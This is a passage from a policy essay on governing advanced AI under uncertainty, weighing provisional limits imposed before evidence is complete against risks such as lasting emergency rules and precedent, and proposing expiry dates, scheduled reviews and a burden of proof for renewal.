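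None of these substitutes makes a hidden reason as good as a reason everyone can examine. They can support decisions that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a shipment of chips until an inspector has visited, but an irreversible step such as a military strike needs much stronger support.

### Limits first, reasons later

The UN panel's evidence dilemma also supports acting before the evidence is complete. Bengio told reporters in July that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The argument is that if a catastrophe would be irreversible and negotiations take years, governments should impose limits now and justify them to everyone else later.

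The pace of AI progress lends this some support. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Diplomats needed about thirty months to negotiate the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. If the trend held for thirty months, the length of those tasks would grow about twentyfold at the slower rate and about 180-fold at the faster one.

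Delay also makes limits harder to impose. Chesterman recalls David Collingridge's dilemma that early action on a new technology is easy but uncertain, while waiting brings clearer evidence but makes the problem harder to fix. As examples of acting too early and too late, he cites the American moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, which put the country behind, and the two decades governments waited before confronting the harms of social media.

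The obvious objection is that provisional rules tend to last. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law. Governments can also fail to keep promises to listen later. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office looked at 77 major federal rules on which agencies had invited comments only after issuing them in final form. For 26 of them, the agencies had neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

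An exception can also become a precedent for other governments. Chesterman notes that some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as illegal but legitimate, and Russia later cited such arguments over Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If a Council member bombed a data centre first and explained itself afterwards, a less careful government could claim the same exception.

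An AI halt that prevented a catastrophe would look the same as one that was never needed. Its supporters would credit the halt, while sceptics would say the danger had never existed. The halt might also block the experiments that could settle the dispute. Anyone who imposes a temporary limit therefore has to fund research that could show the limit to be unnecessary.

An expiry date is the simplest protection, and treaty law makes it important to include one. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state usually cannot withdraw from a treaty with no provision on termination or withdrawal. An unforeseen change of circumstances releases it only in narrow cases. He suggests that a fixed time limit, followed by a conference to vote on an extension, could be a stopgap while governments work out better conditions for relaxing the agreement.

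Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority and every later one needs 60 percent. The same system would be risky for an AI training limit because the danger may grow while the majority for renewal shrinks. A safer version would raise the limit by one step if a renewal failed, instead of ending it.

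Scheduled reviews help only if the reviewers can change the rule. The UN panel's annual report would be a natural basis for these reviews, with a vote at the Global Dialogue a few months later. States outside the Council would need to take part in that vote, since governments that gain from a limit are poor judges of when to end it.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on those who want the limit to continue. If they had to prove that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, the limit would lapse because, according to the dilemma, that evidence will come too late. A fairer standard would require them to show that a serious danger is still plausible on the latest evidence, that they have looked for evidence against it, and that a looser limit would not be enough. They would also have to answer the objections outsiders raised during the previous period.
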